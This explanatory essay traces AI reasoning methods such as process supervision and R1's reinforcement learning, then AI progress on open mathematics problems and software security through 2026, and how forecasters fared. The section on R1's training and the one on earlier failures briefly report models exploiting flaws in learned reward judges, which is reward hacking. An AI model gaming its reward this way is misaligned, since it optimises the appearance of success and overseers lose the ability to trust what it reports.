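Rewarding only the final answer also rewards faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI addressed this by training a verifier on judgements of each reasoning step, a method called process supervision. This verifier beat those trained on final answers at every quantity of training data they tried. The improvement was about 8%, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). *TextualVerifier* (2025) reports the resulting accuracy on MATH as 78.2%, higher than GPT-4o later scored with a single attempt.

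People made the judgements, and *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) notes that this is hard to scale. Several groups, listed in *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024), instead estimated the judgements by having a model complete a solution many times from a given step and counting how often it reached the right answer. If it rarely did, the step was probably wrong or unhelpful.

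R1 got its results without better judgements of individual reasoning steps, though a reader of this literature in mid-2024 might reasonably have expected the next advance to come from them.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero, starting from a 671-billion-parameter model that had learned only to predict text. The researchers gave it no examples of human reasoning to imitate. Each training step went as follows:

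1. The model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. The prompt told it to write its reasoning between two markers and then give its answer.
2. A program compared each final answer with the known one and gave a reward of 1 or 0. For programming problems, it ran the code against test cases. A second reward depended on whether the model had used the markers properly.
3. The program compared each attempt with the other attempts at the same question.
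4. The training procedure made better-than-average attempts more probable and worse-than-average ones less probable, while limiting how far the model could move at once.

The comparison in the third step uses the formula

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where r is the attempt's own reward. Ignoring the reward for format, if 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct one gets a value of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A success therefore counts for more when successes are rare.

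Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, although the reward did not depend on length. It increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and it used the word "wait" much more often after about step 8,000. At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer, and both length and accuracy jumped, so the model's progress was not entirely spontaneous.

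R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand readable examples and further rounds of training, which brought the AIME score to 79.8%. DeepSeek says training both models cost $294,000, excluding the base model.

Most of R1's method was already public. Cobbe's verifiers and STaR had used final answers to sort good reasoning from bad, and DeepSeek itself had published the group comparison, Group Relative Policy Optimization, in 2024. R1's contribution was to apply these ideas directly to a very large model, with a simple reward, thousands of training steps and room for very long answers. When it announced o1, OpenAI said only that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought, so it is unknown how closely the two methods match.

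DeepSeek also tried two of the more prominent precursors and dropped them. To reward individual steps, it had to decide what counts as a step and whether each one was correct, and the model learned to exploit flaws in any judge that was itself a trained model. Tree search in the style of AlphaGo struggled because text has vastly more possible continuations than chess. Guo and colleagues caution that these failures do not prove the methods useless. Still, someone who correctly predicted that AlphaGo's success would carry over to language might have expected it to happen through the wrong method.

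### What outsiders could tell before o1

Several people had said publicly that they were working on combining language models with methods from game-playing systems. In June 2023, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the company's Gemini model would combine strengths of AlphaGo-type systems with the language abilities of large models. The following month Noam Brown, known for programs that beat professional poker players, joined OpenAI and said he would try to generalize search methods from games. He noted that AlphaGo had spent about a minute on each move, and argued that people might pay a thousand times more for an answer if it was valuable enough.

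In November 2023, Reuters described an OpenAI project called Q* that could solve school-level mathematics problems. In July 2024, it reported on a reasoning project code-named Strawberry, which one of its sources compared to STaR. Strawberry turned out to be o1. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, an interview published after o1's release, calls the combination of language models with AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories. Lightman's place on the team also links o1 to the published work on process supervision.

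In August 2024, researchers from Google DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley published an even closer precursor. They showed that extra computing power at answer time could let a model beat one 14 times larger on problems the smaller model could already sometimes solve.

Specialists recognised the approach when o1 appeared. In van Doorn's thread *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* (2024), on an online forum for machine learning and theorem proving, Jason Rute wrote within minutes that the method was very reminiscent of what already worked for formal proofs, which a computer can check. OpenAI had itself applied expert iteration to such proofs in early 2022.

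By July 2024, an attentive outsider could therefore have known what OpenAI was attempting and roughly how. But none of these statements or reports gave a score that would have let anyone forecast 74% on AIME. On release day, Brown said that OpenAI wanted future versions to think for hours, days or even weeks (quoted in *o1*, 2024).

### Did earlier failures count against the idea?

A sceptic in 2023 could have argued that reinforcement learning had done little for reasoning in language models. STaR scored poorly on word problems, and models tended to exploit learned rewards. DeepSeek's early runs, on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, did not meaningfully improve AIME scores. The models wrote longer answers but began to repeat themselves. There were also many rival ideas. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists about a hundred works from 2022 and 2023, including proposals to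 arrange a model's thoughts in trees or graphs or to have several models debate, and a paper titled *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*.

The failures look less damaging given how the method learns. If all 16 attempts at a question fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing about how to solve it. If a model solves a question with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^16. This is under 2% when p is 0.1%, about 15% when p is 1%, and 93% when p is 15.6%, R1-Zero's starting accuracy on AIME. These figures are only illustrative, because real questions vary in difficulty, but they show how the same procedure could improve a stronger model greatly while barely helping a weak one. Zelikman and colleagues had written in 2022 that the starting model must already do better than chance.

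A small model specialised in mathematics could also meet this requirement. Guo and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, before any o1 output could have entered its training data. After this training it scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the developer's instruction-tuned version. If a result like this had been published before o1, it would have given forecasters the weak early score they lacked.

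The precursors left open how large the jump would be and when it would come, but they did give a reason to measure how often the best models not trained to reason solved hard problems with checkable answers. By 2024 GPT-4o, one such model, was solving about one in eleven AIME problems, often enough for reinforcement learning to have correct solutions to reinforce.

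## Research mathematics and software security, 2023 to 2026

Models like o1 and R1 improved at mathematics by practising on problems with known answers. Open problems have no known answers, and many mathematicians doubted that skill at exam questions would carry over to research. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found the proof with the company's Claude model. The first published steps toward such results came three years earlier.

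### Three early systems, 2023 and 2024

In December 2023, Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described FunSearch in the journal *Nature*. One of its tasks was the cap set problem, which concerns lists of n digits, each of them 0, 1 or 2. Three different lists form a forbidden triple if their digits add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. The goal is to find the largest collection of lists with no forbidden triple. The answer for two-digit lists is 4 out of 9, but nobody knows the answer for the 6,561 eight-digit lists.

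FunSearch looked for a short program that gives every list a priority:

1. A language model received two good programs from earlier rounds and wrote a new one.
2. A fixed routine ran the new program and added lists to a collection in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a forbidden triple.
3. The size of the collection became the program's score, and the best programs went into later prompts.

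FunSearch found a collection of 512 lists, beating the record of 496. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician and co-author, valued the result because he could read the winning program and learn from it. The computer scientist Ernest Davis described the language model's part more modestly, as generating mutations for a genetic algorithm. The method works only when a program can score each attempt.

Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le, who had tested language models on pronouns in 2018, and three colleagues followed with AlphaGeometry in January 2024. Its deduction engine listed everything that follows from a geometric diagram. Many proofs also need a point or line that is not in the diagram, such as the midpoint of a side. When the engine could not complete a proof, a language model suggested a point or line to add, and the engine tried again. The model was trained on 100 million artificial examples instead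 of human proofs. On 30 past Olympiad problems, the engine alone solved 14 and the full system solved 25, about as many as an average gold medallist.

AlphaProof, announced in July 2024, wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Google DeepMind used its Gemini model to translate about a million problems into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for proofs in the style of AlphaZero and trained on those that Lean accepted. Together with a newer version of AlphaGeometry, it solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and finished one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the contest problems by hand, and the programs took up to three days, while students get nine hours. Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, said one construction was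 well beyond what he had thought such programs could do, but stressed how much extra time they had needed.

Two months later, Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, compared working with o1 to advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student.

### AlphaEvolve and Olympiad gold, 2025

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, extended FunSearch's method to programs hundreds of lines long. Tao and three colleagues tried it on 67 problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. It slightly improved the best known result on 23, equalled it on 36 and fell short on the rest. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the four, thought an expert might have matched any single result in a few months.

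In July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their solutions in ordinary language and finished within the students' time limit. Few mathematicians had expected this so soon. Quanta Magazine calls it the tipping point because people who had dismissed the models began to try them.

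In October, Ernest Ryu of the University of California, Los Angeles used ChatGPT to work on a 42-year-old open question about an optimisation method. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs that contained useful steps. Ryu, an expert, checked everything it produced, put the correct steps into new prompts, and had a proof of a simplified version after about 12 hours of work.

### Small Erdős problems, October 2025 to May 2026

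The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, ranging from curiosities to central questions. In 2023 Thomas Bloom began listing them on a website, which AI companies later used as a benchmark.

Many of the early successes were literature searches. In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about problem 339, and it found a published solution, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* By February 2026, AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to the solved list, mostly in this way.

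Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, and Liam Price, who has no mathematics degree, wanted a model to solve a problem that no human had solved. On Christmas Day they announced that GPT-5.2 had solved Erdős problem 333, but within hours another user found that Erdős himself had settled it in 1977. Barreto and Price succeeded with problem 728 on 4 January, and nobody could find an earlier proof. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that the answer was unknown, so they learned to make the problem sound easier than it was.

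Most specialists thought these results were minor. That January, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who followed the field closely, said in a podcast quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge that the models were at "about the level of a contest problem". In February, Scientific American wrote that AI was "nowhere near being able to solve major open problems in math". In the same article, Andrew Sutherland of MIT called the models useful research assistants and said that colleagues who had tried only earlier versions did not yet appreciate this.

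### First Proof, February and June 2026

Eleven mathematicians designed a test called First Proof so that AI could not simply look up the answers in the literature. They chose ten small theorems they had proved but not yet published, and gave everyone a week to try to prove them with AI.

In the organisers' own trials, the models wrote a confident proof for every problem, but only two were correct. A nearly identical proof of one of those two had already been published. OpenAI thought six of its ten solutions were probably right, though human experts had given feedback during the work. Howlett (2026), in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, concluded that AI was not about to replace mathematicians. Litt had expected two or three correct solutions from public models. Barreto was disappointed. Scott Armstrong of Sorbonne University reported that colleagues were in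 shock.

*For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, put the count higher in June, at around six to eight, though she noted that nobody had formally graded that round. Litt also became more impressed after analysing the results, and wrote that the technology was very likely "bigger than the computer". In a second round with stricter rules, four AI systems together solved seven of ten new problems.

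The table shows how much depended on whether anyone knew the answer beforehand.

| Test | Results published | Who knew the answers | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry | July 2024 | The examiners | 4 of 6 |
| Olympiad, several models | July 2025 | The examiners | 5 of 6 |
| Erdős problems listed as open, Google DeepMind | January 2026 | Nobody, as far as the list showed | 4 of 700, plus 9 found in old papers |
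| First Proof, organisers' own trials | February 2026 | The organisers | 2 of 10 |
| Erdős problems listed as open, Google DeepMind | May 2026 | Nobody, as far as the list showed | 9 of 353 |
| First Proof, second round | June 2026 | The organisers | 7 of 10 |

The rates in the third and fifth rows are low partly because an open problem may have no short proof, or none that people can find. A problem with a known answer has at least one proof that people can find, and an Olympiad problem has a short one. The rate rose from 0.6% to 2.5% in four months, but the second set included only problems already written in formal logic, which may have been easier for the system. At 2.5%, a company that can afford to try 400 problems of similar difficulty can expect to solve ten.

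### From unit distances to ten open problems, May to August 2026

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a 1946 conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2n such pairs, and cleverer spacing gives slightly more. Erdős conjectured that the maximum never grows much faster than n, meaning it stays below n^(1+ε) for every positive ε once n is large. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed positive δ, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before.

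OpenAI published comments from nine mathematicians with the result. Gowers wrote that he would have recommended it to a leading journal without hesitation, and that "no previous AI-generated proof has come close to that". Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the Washington Post that the company had not specialised the model for mathematics and that the model had worked without human input.

*AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) appeared in *Nature* the next day but was evidently written before the news. It reported that current models could write proofs of three or four pages at most. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind thought ten-page proofs might come soon but hundred-page proofs were still out of reach. He hoped AI and mathematicians would share a Fields Medal by 2030. Litt was relatively unimpressed by the results so far, but thought the sceptics were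 wrong about the future. He was puzzled that models that knew so much and reasoned well were not already making big discoveries.

In July, public models began to settle long-standing conjectures. On 10 July, GPT-5.6 Sol proved the 50-year-old cycle double cover conjecture in about an hour. The conjecture says that any network that stays connected when any one link is removed has a collection of loops that uses every link exactly twice. Ten days later, Alpöge announced that Anthropic's Claude Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when a system of polynomial equations can be reversed.

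On 1 August, OpenAI published results that an internal version of its next model, Astra, had produced on ten long-standing problems. The solutions cost about $2,000 in tokens at GPT-5.6 Sol prices. That figure excludes the cost of failed attempts, and the company had tried other major problems without success.

Litt called the results "a big deal". Within a day, Alpöge had solved five of the ten problems with Fable, using a generic prompt and no internet access. Gary Marcus, who had criticised GPT-2 in 2020, mocked OpenAI for not running a control group. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, agreed that OpenAI should have tested its older model too but, unlike Marcus, took Fable's success as evidence that existing models were better than people had thought. As with written reasoning steps in 2020, part of the ability was available before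 anyone asked for it. But choosing good problems also matters, and Alpöge already knew that a model could solve these ten.

### Navier–Stokes, September 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow must stay smooth or can "blow up", with some quantity growing without limit in a finite time.

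On 3 September 2026, Tao (2026) wrote that an answer generated mainly by AI was "increasingly realistic", and worried that it might leave mathematicians with little to build on. OpenAI announced a solution five days later. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that, hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted related results that he and Alpöge had obtained with substantial help from AI. They had proved blowup for several fluid equations with a smooth external force. They also had a proof for a modified form of Navier–Stokes, but Lean had not finished checking it.

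The human contribution was larger here than in the unit distance result. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, traced Buckmaster and Alpöge's strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who build a solution by repeatedly adding small, rapid ripples that the existing flow amplifies. Tao links to a paper of theirs from October 2024, so a specialist could have seen this approach emerging almost two years earlier. Buckmaster called the episode "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the 1997 chess match, in a statement quoted by De Toffoli and Duede (2026) in *After Math*.

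OpenAI's formal proof settled the problem, but its written proof was less satisfactory. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the written proof did not correspond to the formal one. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the stronger result that a blowup can occur without any outside force.

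### The Riemann hypothesis, November 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function. For large enough s it is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and mathematicians extend it to other complex numbers. Some of its zeros are easy to find. The hypothesis says that all the others have real part exactly 1/2, which would fix how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Since 1896 mathematicians had known only that the real parts lie between 0 and 1, so a zero might be almost 1/2 away from the line.

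In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had asked an unreleased Claude model to prove the hypothesis. The model failed but found a new result on a related problem about prime numbers. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

On 6 October, OpenAI released several hundred results at once. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives a count of 372, while others counted up to 722 manuscripts. One result concerned the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that keeps zeros a fixed distance from the edges of the critical strip. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that by November, AI had proved that no zero is more than 3/8 from the critical line. At dinner the night before Alpöge's announcement,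 someone asked him whether a full proof by AI was still several years off, and he advised against being sure.

Alpöge's proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and written versions ran to over 250,000 pages. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge says he found a way to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding real case, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. His timeline runs from one of OpenAI's October results to 16 November.

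*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof the next day. Volunteers confirmed that the formal statement matched the hypothesis, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accepted it. People have barely begun to understand the proof. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked it as the least "digested" of three results announced the same day.

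In 2024, Sutherland said that an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis was "not one I'd want to meet". After Alpöge's proof appeared, Sutherland compiled the code himself and called the proof a historic moment. In September 2024, Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might solve the problem. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that AI could not have found it without an exceptional mathematician. Alpöge's own account supports this argument more for the early stages of the work than for the later ones. The mathematician Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compared the proof to Move 37, AlphaGo's most famous move against Lee Sedol.

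### Who predicted it

In February 2019, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that a program like GPT-2 with a thousand times more data and computing power would learn to add large numbers. He then imagined giving a model near-infinite resources and the prompt "P != NP", a conjecture as famous as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, considers the passage prescient. GPT-3 partly confirmed the forecast about addition in 2020, but the P != NP scenario had no date, so it gave little practical warning.

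In June 2023, Terence Tao wrote that he expected "2026-level AI" to be a "trustworthy co-author" in mathematical research if people used it properly. This prediction was bold at the time but, if anything, too cautious. Yet *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that about a month before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Tao suggested 2050 for that problem. In March he had said that mathematicians prize the problem because they were fairly sure a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

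The closest match was a speculative scenario, published by the writer L Rudolf L in February 2025, in which Google DeepMind solves a Millennium Prize problem almost entirely with AI in 2025 or 2026. The scenario was right about the date and the type of problem but wrong about the company.

That September, a seminar audience member asked the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström whether a human or an AI would settle the Riemann hypothesis. He answered, "I'll put my money on AI," but gave no date. Häggström (2026) recalls the answer from a recording in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*.

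*Forward looking*, a blog post from early 2026, predicted that by the end of the year AI would both write and check research-level proofs better than the median professional mathematician. It deliberately left out proofs in Lean, so Alpöge's result does not count. An event on the same day is a better fit for the prediction about checking. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI, and within about eight hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

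### Which step should have changed expectations

FunSearch's result was new, but it gave little reason to expect language models to produce proofs. At the 2025 Olympiad, general models reasoned at length in ordinary language, though only on problems built to have short solutions. The best early evidence came in January and February 2026. Problem 728 was apparently open, and First Proof used problems whose answers almost nobody could look up. Neither result was impressive as mathematics, but together they removed the main reason to think that the models could only repeat what they had read, three months before the unit distance result. Headlines at the time emphasised how many problems the models had failed to solve.

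After May, it was hard to argue that prominent conjectures were out of reach, but people still gave too much weight to recent failures. In early August, OpenAI said it had solved no Millennium problem, and five weeks later it solved one. Anthropic's failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis came three months before the proof. Each failure was evidence about one model on a limited budget, and both models and budgets were growing quickly.

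Forecasters' failure to predict the Riemann proof itself was more excusable, because partial results are a poor guide to full proofs. Brian Conrey showed in 1989 that at least two fifths of the zeros lie on the critical line, and no proof followed for 37 years. The result that kept all zeros away from the edges of the critical strip was a different kind of advance, and it justified a forecast much earlier than 2035, which was still the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus days before the proof. But it came only about a month and a half before Alpöge's announcement, which left very little time to act on it.

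### Software flaws and ciphers

A similar jump occurred in software security, including in Lean itself. For years, people found very few serious bugs in Lean's kernel, the small program that every proof must pass. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of such discoveries in 2026, as AI models became very good at finding bugs. Breitner responded by writing a checker with its own proof of correctness, which volunteers later used on the Riemann proof.

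Early signs that language models could find and exploit software flaws appeared in 2024. In April, Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois reported that GPT-4 could exploit 13 of 15 known flaws when given a description of each, but only one without the descriptions, which suggested that finding flaws was harder than exploiting them. In November, Google announced that its Big Sleep agent had found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program.

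A contest run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, showed a clearer trend. The entrants' systems found 22 planted flaws in the semi-final of August 2024, and 54 in the final a year later, along with 18 real ones. In May 2025, the researcher Sean Heelan tested OpenAI's o3 on a known flaw in Linux, and it found the flaw in 8 of 100 attempts. It also found a new flaw in the same software. Forecasters can extrapolate from weak but measurable results like these.

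*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports that more than 100,000 new flaws were on record by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and that the security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%. Mowshowitz compares Anthropic's Mythos model to Astra. Mythos could find flaws without being told where to look, while other models could often find the same ones once someone showed them the relevant code.

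Published work gave less warning of progress in cryptography. From 2022, researchers at Meta had trained neural networks to break weakened forms of lattice-based encryption, but these were a different kind of system from Anthropic's language model Mythos. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Finding the attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the report, before anyone had put it into use.

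## How forecasters did, 2021 to 2026

Most of the predictions about mathematics described so far were remarks in blog posts, talks and interviews. Since 2021, several groups have collected forecasts more systematically, by asking many people for numbers or dates and comparing the answers with what happened. These forecasters usually expected slower progress than occurred. They did fairly well when they could extrapolate from a series of past measurements and badly when they couldn't.

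### How people record expectations

In the best-known surveys, AI researchers estimate when AI will reach various milestones. Each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), wording can affect the answers, the people who reply may not be representative, and respondents may stay too close to a number they have just seen.

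The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly so the organisers can see whether individuals change their minds. The panel has more than 330 computer scientists, economists and other specialists. It also has 60 "superforecasters", a name that the psychologist Phil Tetlock and colleagues gave to the most accurate 2% of entrants in an earlier forecasting tournament, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

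On platforms such as Metaculus, anyone can enter a forecast and revise it until the question closes. In prediction markets, people bet by trading contracts whose price serves as a probability. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million such questions and contracts. The probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some important areas.

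A fair test of a crowd's foresight uses forecasts from well before the outcome, because the final estimate can make the crowd look more far-sighted than it was. In December 2021, Barnett (2021) opened the Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* The crowd's last estimate was 95% and the result was 94.8%, but forecasters could look up recent scores by the time they made that estimate.

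Forecasts are a better record of surprise than memory, because once an ability exists, people easily find reasons why it was bound to appear. Forecasts can also show how sure the forecasters were. If a forecaster gives a 90% chance that a score will land between 5% and 25%, and it comes out at 50%, the result was a surprise by their own standard.

### Steinhardt's contest, 2021

In August 2021, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid for a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Contestants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The table gives their central forecasts for the first year, in percent.

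| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7 | 50.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0 | 75.3 |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the system | 70.4 | 66.6 |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the contestants' 90% ranges. The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%, and the contestants had not expected 52% until 2025. Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly bold.

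The MATH result also depended on when Google published its Minerva model, which scored 50.3%. Minerva came out on the date the forecasts were for. One day earlier, the best score would have been around 7%, and the same forecast would have been too high. When a year's progress comes in one paper, forecasters can miss badly even if they are roughly right about how much progress the year will bring.

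Poor incentives may explain the contestants' errors, since they earned only about $20 per question on average. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, for a separate MATH forecast without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that the score would exceed 50% by 2026.

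### The tournament of 2022

In 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 questions with known outcomes. The table shows the probability, in percent, that each group gave the AI progress that occurred. QuALITY tests how well models understand long texts.

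| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |

Better language models raised all four results, so the four misses are not independent. But the forecasters were not pessimistic about all technology. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, when it actually cost $7.50, and their forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air was at least 30 times too high.

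The institute also compared the forecasters with two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. On average, individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still did not beat the trend rule. This comparison covers all 38 questions, many of them about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules.

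### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited its readers to forecast the coming year, and 421 did. They were far from typical, as half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The research group Epoch AI analysed the results with the survey's organisers. In the table, RE-Bench scores are relative to human experts, whose score is set to 1, and the other figures are percentages.

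| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55 | 88 | 80.9 |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35 | 62 | 82 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5 | 60 | 72.6 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2 | 40 | 40.7 |

FrontierMath now has 338 problems, according to Epoch AI, which developed it with funding from OpenAI. The forecast was nearly perfect largely because OpenAI announced during the survey that its o3 model had scored 24%, and later respondents gave much higher forecasts. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that the earlier respondents' median for the end of 2025 was already too low by the end of 2024. People who knew about o3 had to predict a rise from 24% to about 40%, which is much easier than predicting one from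 2%.

On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI read the respondents' explanations and found two likely causes. Some respondents remarked that the tasks were hard but did not extend the existing trend. Others thought companies would hesitate to publish high scores because the scores would suggest that their models could attack computer systems.

Respondents did worse on some questions about effects outside the benchmarks. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological, chemical and similar weapons from medium to high, and it did. Many had argued, probably correctly, that models would not invent a truly new threat, but the rating could also rise if a model gave meaningful help to someone with only basic training.

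They also expected the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. The survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. But they overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when the result was about 0.6%.

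### Famous problems in mathematics

Nobody could chart progress towards solving a famous open problem the way they could chart a benchmark score. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve one, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median estimate was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

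The LEAP panel considered a similar question in August and September 2025, shortly after AI systems reached gold at the Olympiad. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A straight line between the last two figures reaches 50% in about 2037, 17 years earlier than the researchers' median date. The groups and questions differed, so the gap does not measure how much anyone changed their mind.

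The LEAP figures are also an imprecise measure of what people expected from AI. The prize rules require a wait of at least two years between publication and payment. Many forecasters who gave low probabilities said this made the 2027 and 2030 dates nearly impossible, however good the models became. Others disagreed about how much help counts as substantial.

Todd had given it only a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. He expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. The distinction was reasonable in 2025, when almost all available scores came from problems with known answers. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the prediction in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

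### The LEAP panel's benchmark forecasts

The panel's benchmark forecasts were often too low as well. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader pointed out in a comment that the section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, about three more than the forecast for 2026, so a few extra problems were enough to reach the score expected for 2030.

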